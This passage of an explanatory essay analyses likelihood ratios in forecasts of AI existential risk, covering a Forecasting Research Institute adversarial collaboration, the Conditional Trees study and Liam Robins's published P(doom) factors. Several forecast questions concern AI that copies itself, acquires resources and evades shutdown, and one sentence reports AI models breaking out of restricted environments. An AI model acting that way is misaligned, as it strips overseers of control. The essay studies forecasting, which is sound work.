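For Alice, using base-10 logarithms, this is 0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888), or about 0.0045. The answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, which would put the question among the best for the worried group.

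Dividing by each person's present uncertainty lets us compare people. Someone at 0.1% is already almost certain, so even a perfect answer would have a value of only 0.0034 for them, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%.

A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's mind. Two AI disasters with rising death tolls would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 13. But sceptics gave these disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question scored poorly.

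### The ratios behind the forecasts

The median worried participant's best question would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 9.5% for the median sceptic's. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate these figures with two imaginary questions that would remove about as much uncertainty.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
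| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Implied ratio if it happens | 1/5 | 3.5 |
| Implied ratio if it doesn't | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The worried participant's odds fall by a factor of 5, from 1:3 to about 1:15. This person thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The sceptic's odds rise by a factor of 3.5, from 1:99 to about 1:29. These updates are about as strong as those from the damp patch and the low pressure in the pump example.

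The same calculation gives implied ratios for the real questions. In the table, each group starts from its original median, 25% for the worried participants and 0.10% for the sceptics. The ratios are rough because a group's medians before and after may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group's risk if it happens | Implied ratio | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Implied ratio |
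|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 1/16 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 1/5 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 2 | 0.20% | 2 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1 | 1.00% | 10 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1.2 | 1.00% | 10 |

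Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The worried group would treat a theoretical solution to alignment as powerful evidence of safety, while the median sceptic would not treat it as evidence. Both groups would double their odds of catastrophe if there were a war, which would leave the ratio between their odds unchanged.

Members of the worried group disagreed about the evaluators' finding, even though the ratio for it was 1. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected. Others would be reassured that the tests had detected it, and some thought these effects would cancel out.

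Participants may also have pictured different events when they answered the same question, and so given ratios for different evidence. Asked about an AI system that "resists being shut down", a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines an incident that only technically counts. Some events, such as strict new AI rules, may change the risk as well as being evidence about it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took both effects into account, as a likelihood ratio requires, but the wording did not make clear that they should.

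Apart from one question that ran to 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is reasonable, since a superforecaster's change of mind suggests that something important has happened. But a sceptic who updates on that event and again on the superforecasters' reaction to it will count much of the same evidence twice.

### Five per cent of the gap

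Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much closer learning the answer to each question would bring people on opposite sides. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. They illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
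|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 148 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 199 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 123 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

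If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart. The gap is expected to shrink only because evaluators probably won't find them, and Yael will then lower their estimate a little. Even then, Yael's odds will be more than 120 times Blake's. People usually hope for a different kind of convergence, where each side moves towards the other.

Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take four or five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. However, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the cruxes are probably correlated, since AI is more likely to write and deploy other AI in a world where it seeks power. Nobody asked participants how they would update if several events happened together, so their answers don't show how much a second or third event would change their estimates.

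### Priors, arguments or missing questions

The dispute seems to stem partly from the two sides starting with different reference classes. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Worried participants often began from the record of newly dominant species, such as humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction. Resolving a crux about AI in 2030 would not settle which reference class to use.

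The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that powerful AI will probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by then, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

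The groups also gave different weight to the same arguments. Worried participants were more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the table of implied ratios, a theoretical solution likewise mattered only to the worried group, while a demonstrated danger mattered mostly to the sceptics. Groups that differ in this way would still disagree even if they started from the same prior, because they would multiply it by different ratios.

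It is also possible that nobody has found the right question. Strong disagreement doesn't rule out a single question that would settle most of it, although the Forecasting Research Institute doubts that one question could do much, on the grounds that people who disagree this strongly would already disagree less if it existed. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves describe an imaginary pair who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether it happens would settle nearly their whole dispute. Real participants could have been like this, but the study is fairly good evidence that most were not, at least for the questions they were asked.

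The remaining gap probably comes from differences in both priors and likelihood ratios. The study can't separate the two because participants explained their current estimates in prose instead of giving a prior and a ratio for each existing argument. Those numbers would have shown how much each contributed to the factor of 200.

### Looking for more informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who named events that would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction by AI. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, answered them with conditional forecasts.

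The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

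The best interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove about 6% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average. The second best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic rights, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best platform question, at 0.3%, was whether researchers would succeed in aligning superhuman AI.

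Being nine times as informative as platforms' questions is a modest achievement, because platforms usually pick questions that interest people in their own right. The sample was also small, and the eight forecasters gave some of their answers very quickly. As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment.

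A high score shows only that people expect the answer to change their minds. They may react more or less than they predicted, as Edwards's participants reacted less than Bayes's rule required. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration also run until 2030, so their implied ratios can't be tested against events yet. The sceptics' favourite question is whether the median superforecaster in 2030 will put the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, close to the 2.1% from the 2022 tournament. Extinction is less likely than that, so superforecasters would have to raise their estimates considerably by 2030 for the answer to be yes.

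The question about self-copying AI may be harder to settle. Companies have reported AI models breaking out of restricted environments, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also pointed out that one of the possible criteria, which requires the equivalent of a team of engineers, would be much harder to meet than the others. Two people could therefore agree on what had happened and still disagree about whether it counted.

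### One person's published factors

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Liam Robins, then a mathematics student in Washington, combined a chain of premises with what he called Bayes factors. He took the premises from a list of 11 reasons for not expecting doom, compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk. Robins gave each reason a probability and combined them into an "inside view" estimate of a 30.6% chance of doom by 2040.

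He soon raised this to 37.5%, apparently because research by the AI company Anthropic had persuaded him that AI was less likely to be aligned by default. He cut his probability of alignment by default from 40% to 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1/4. His odds of doom rose by a factor of only 1.4, because things could also go well or badly in other ways.

Robins then adjusted the inside view for three outside considerations. He loosened all three factors a few weeks later in a debate with Shapira. Shapira published the debate, with a transcript, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

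| Consideration | Original factor | Factor after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have failed | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters think the risk is low | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AI developers and senior officials don't seem alarmed | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| All three multiplied | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Final estimate | 3.38% | 8% |

Robins mistakenly multiplied the probability by his Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, and got 37.5% × 0.09 = 3.38%. Starting from 37.5%, or odds of 3 to 5, the same factors give odds of about 0.054 to 1, or 5.1%. His reduction corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1/17, although the factors he stated multiply to about 1/11. After the debate, the correct answer would have been about 12%.

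A reader noticed a symptom of this when he calculated that the original factors could never produce an estimate above 9%, even for someone whose inside view was 100%. Under Bayes's rule, no finite ratio can reduce a probability of 100%, and the same factors would have reduced 99% only to 90%.

### Evidence and distrust

For only one of the three factors did the argument compare the probability of the same observation under both hypotheses, as Bayes's rule requires. Robins reasoned that AI developers are substantially more likely to believe their work is safe if it is safe than if it is dangerous. One can argue about whether 0.6 is the right number for that comparison.

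The factor for failed predictions doesn't work this way. In the debate, Shapira asked what the world would look like just before an extinction in 2027. People would have seen every earlier prediction of doom fail, just as they would in a world that was going to survive, so the likelihood ratio for humanity's survival so far is close to 1. Robins accepted that he shouldn't have called the factor for failed predictions a Bayes factor, but he still thought it belonged somewhere in the estimate. It is perhaps best understood as a reason to distrust arguments for doom, including his own, much like Ord and colleagues' correction for unsound reasoning.

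The superforecasters' opinion is evidence if they know something Robins doesn't, or are better at interpreting what everyone knows. But his main reason for using it was humility, as he thought that if they disagreed with him, the mistake was probably his. The figure he used, a median of 0.12%, came from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. The collaboration recruited them because their estimates were below 1%, so their median reveals very little about superforecasters in general. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction in the 2022 tournament would have been a fairer figure, though still low.

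The three considerations also overlap. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration compared the worried group's scenarios to the millennium bug, a computer failure widely feared before the year 2000. So the record of failed predictions had already influenced at least one of the forecasts that Robins counted separately. Superforecasters can also see how calm AI developers seem. If the superforecasters' opinion already fully reflected the other two considerations, Robins should have used only their factor of 0.2. Applying it to the odds would have given a probability of 11%, about twice the result of applying all three factors.

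Shapira also objected that Robins had chosen the factors himself, and asked why he hadn't added one for the mass extinctions in Earth's history, which would raise the estimate. Robins replied that those extinctions were weak evidence about one particular danger in the next 20 years, and that he had chosen the considerations he thought most relevant. But when Shapira asked for his intuitive estimate, without the calculation, Robins said 3%. He wrote in his essay that he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he started.

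Robins explained the agreement by saying that his intuition had already been using these considerations, and he had merely spelled them out. That may be true, but we would also expect agreement if he had adjusted the factors until the total felt right, as some of Edwards's participants seem to have done when they could see their totals. The agreement fits both explanations, so it doesn't make the 3% more credible. Robins put little trust in the number, and said his 95% range would run from about one in a thousand to 80 or 90%.

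Shapira wanted to drop the separate factors and put every consideration into one chain. Robins defended the separate factors by giving the example of a person who has convinced himself that vaccines are dangerous. Such a person needs some way for expert opinion to overrule his own reasoning. That seems right, but the example doesn't show how large the correction should be.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

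In August 2026, Robins raised his inside-view estimate to 42.2% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). He had become more doubtful that intelligence leads to moral behaviour, but more hopeful that people would notice a dangerous AI system in time to stop it.

He dropped two of the factors entirely. He now thought that failed prophecies by cranks and religious sects were the wrong comparison for warnings from leading AI researchers. He also called it politically naive to have treated the silence of developers and officials as a sign of safety. The superforecasters remained, but he replaced their factor with a weighted average, giving 60% weight to their estimate of 0.88% and 40% to his own:

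0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins's odds of doom had risen sixfold since the previous year. The new inside view accounts for a factor of only 1.2, and the lighter discount accounts for the remaining factor of 5. As he says himself, most of the increase came from changing the model. By his figures, all the new evidence about his premises was weaker than any of the three original factors, so the two totals alone could lead a reader to overestimate how much a year of AI news had persuaded him.

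Robins says he used to give superforecasters a weight of 80%, although he had multiplied the original probability by 0.2. The two are equivalent if the superforecasters' estimate is treated as zero, because the weighted average is then 20% of the original probability. The earlier factor was therefore a form of averaging, which explains why he applied it to the probability instead of the odds.

If Robins had averaged the log odds with the same weights, he would have gotten about 5% instead of 17%. He acknowledges that both the 60% and the choice of a linear average are largely arbitrary. The two figures he averaged also describe different events, since the superforecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050.

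Robins's treatment of developers' opinions is harder to defend. He originally counted their silence as evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which implies that a public alarm would be evidence of danger. Suppose the chance of silence is 50% in a dangerous world and 83% in a safe one, which gives the ratio of 0.6. The chance of a public alarm is then 50% in the dangerous world and 17% in the safe one, a ratio of about 3. Robins reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help slow the frontier of AI development. On his original reasoning, this should have raised his estimate. He may have been right to abandon that reasoning, because developers can stay silent or speak out for many reasons unrelated to the danger, but in that case the new warnings are also weak evidence.

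Because Robins published every step, readers can find these problems and recalculate the total. Most estimates don't allow this. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post written in about 30 minutes, lowers the probability of doom "vibewise" from 5% to around 1%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 1/5, as strong as the factor Robins first gave to superforecasters, but readers can't tell which evidence produced it.

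### Working backwards from 10%

An AI safety researcher used implied likelihood ratios more carefully in an online discussion with a colleague who was more worried than he was. He put the risk of extinction from an AI accident at about 10% and asked how strong the evidence must be to justify that. His prior was the probability that an accident with a given powerful technology will wipe out humanity. Because there are many such technologies and people try hard not to go extinct, he set it at 0.1%, which he thought was already high for an average technology.

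| Final estimate | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 0.1% | Change in base-10 log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | about 2 |
| 50% | 999 | about 3 |
| 90% | 8,991 | about 4 |

He said he had reached 10% by holistic judgment, not by this calculation. The calculation showed that his estimate implied the arguments about AI and about humanity's poor response to danger favoured catastrophe by more than 100 to 1. He had therefore already accepted a great deal of evidence for the risk. When people tried to raise his estimate with single examples of things going wrong, he was tempted to ask where they thought the 10% had come from.

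The ratio of 111 depends on the prior. If he had started at 1%, he would have needed a ratio of only 11 to reach the same estimate, and at 0.01% he would have needed 1,111. The calculation doesn't show which prior is right, and a person who chooses the prior after the final estimate can make the evidence look as strong or as weak as they like.

Comparing two people's estimates is more reliable. Someone who puts the risk at 50% has nine times the odds of someone who puts it at 10%, so if they share a prior, the first person's likelihood ratio must be nine times the second's, whatever the prior is. They can then look for the arguments that account for the difference. If they can't find any, their priors may differ.
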